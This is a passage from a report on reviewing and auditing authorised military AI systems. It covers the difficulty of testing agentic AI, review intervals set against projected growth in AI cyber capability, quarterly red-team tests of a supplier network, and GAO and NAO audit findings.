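This approach is harder to apply to agents. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists assumptions of ordinary testing that agentic AI challenges, including that evidence stays current, behaviour is repeatable and objectives are stable. An agent's behaviour can change when someone connects it to a new database, even if its own file is unchanged.

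The unit should also review a system at regular intervals when nothing in the table has happened. DoD wants organisations to apply its AI guidance as part of their annual review of controls. In Britain, MOD expects a project's plans to cover how the team will monitor and report on performance through the system's life, so the plan is the place to set the interval.

AI's cyber capabilities can change substantially between annual reviews. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert, was doubling every 4.7 months. Later models exceeded that trend. At the estimated rate, task length would increase nearly sixfold in a year and about 200-fold over a three-year authorisation, though the trend may not hold for that long.

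Suppose the penetration testers needed four working days, or 32 hours, to get from the supplier's inbox to its finished models, and AI could complete six-hour tasks when the official signed. If the institute's trend continued, AI would reach 32 hours after a little more than 11 months, just before the annual review. If the doubling time were three months, AI would reach it after about seven months, and the old estimate would stay in the register for another five months, until the review.

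Even on this trend, an attack is not certain in the eleventh month, because the supplier's defenders may notice an intruder and real networks are messier than test tasks. But the trend is a reason to check more often, and checking is becoming cheaper. Having an AI agent attack a copy of the supplier's network every quarter would replace the extrapolation with a test result. On the same trend, capability grows by just over half in three months, which the register can accommodate. An annual review is still adequate for matters that change more slowly, such as the system boundary and the ratings of harm.

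### What auditors have found

Auditors have found that organisations do not always follow these procedures. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (US Government Accountability Office, 2018) describes a test report showing that one weapon programme had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment. Officials blamed a contractor's error. The case is old and concerns a single programme, but a plan of action should prevent this kind of failure. An authorising official can ask how many of last year's entries in the plan are closed, and have someone test a few of the repairs.

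In the same office's survey of AI projects, only six of ten teams reported identifying operational risks, so an empty plan of action may be a worse sign than a long one.

Britain's National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that independent assessments of 58 critical government IT systems had found basic weaknesses, including in the monitoring that should detect attacks. The systems belonged to departments across government, so the findings provide little evidence about the armed forces in particular. They also apply more to conventional computing than to trained models.

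Auditors of AI could ask for a demonstration, as safety inspectors do. They would choose one authorised system and ask the unit to restore the previous model, produce the log of a particular flight, and name everyone who can replace the model file. These checks would take an afternoon for the drone aid.
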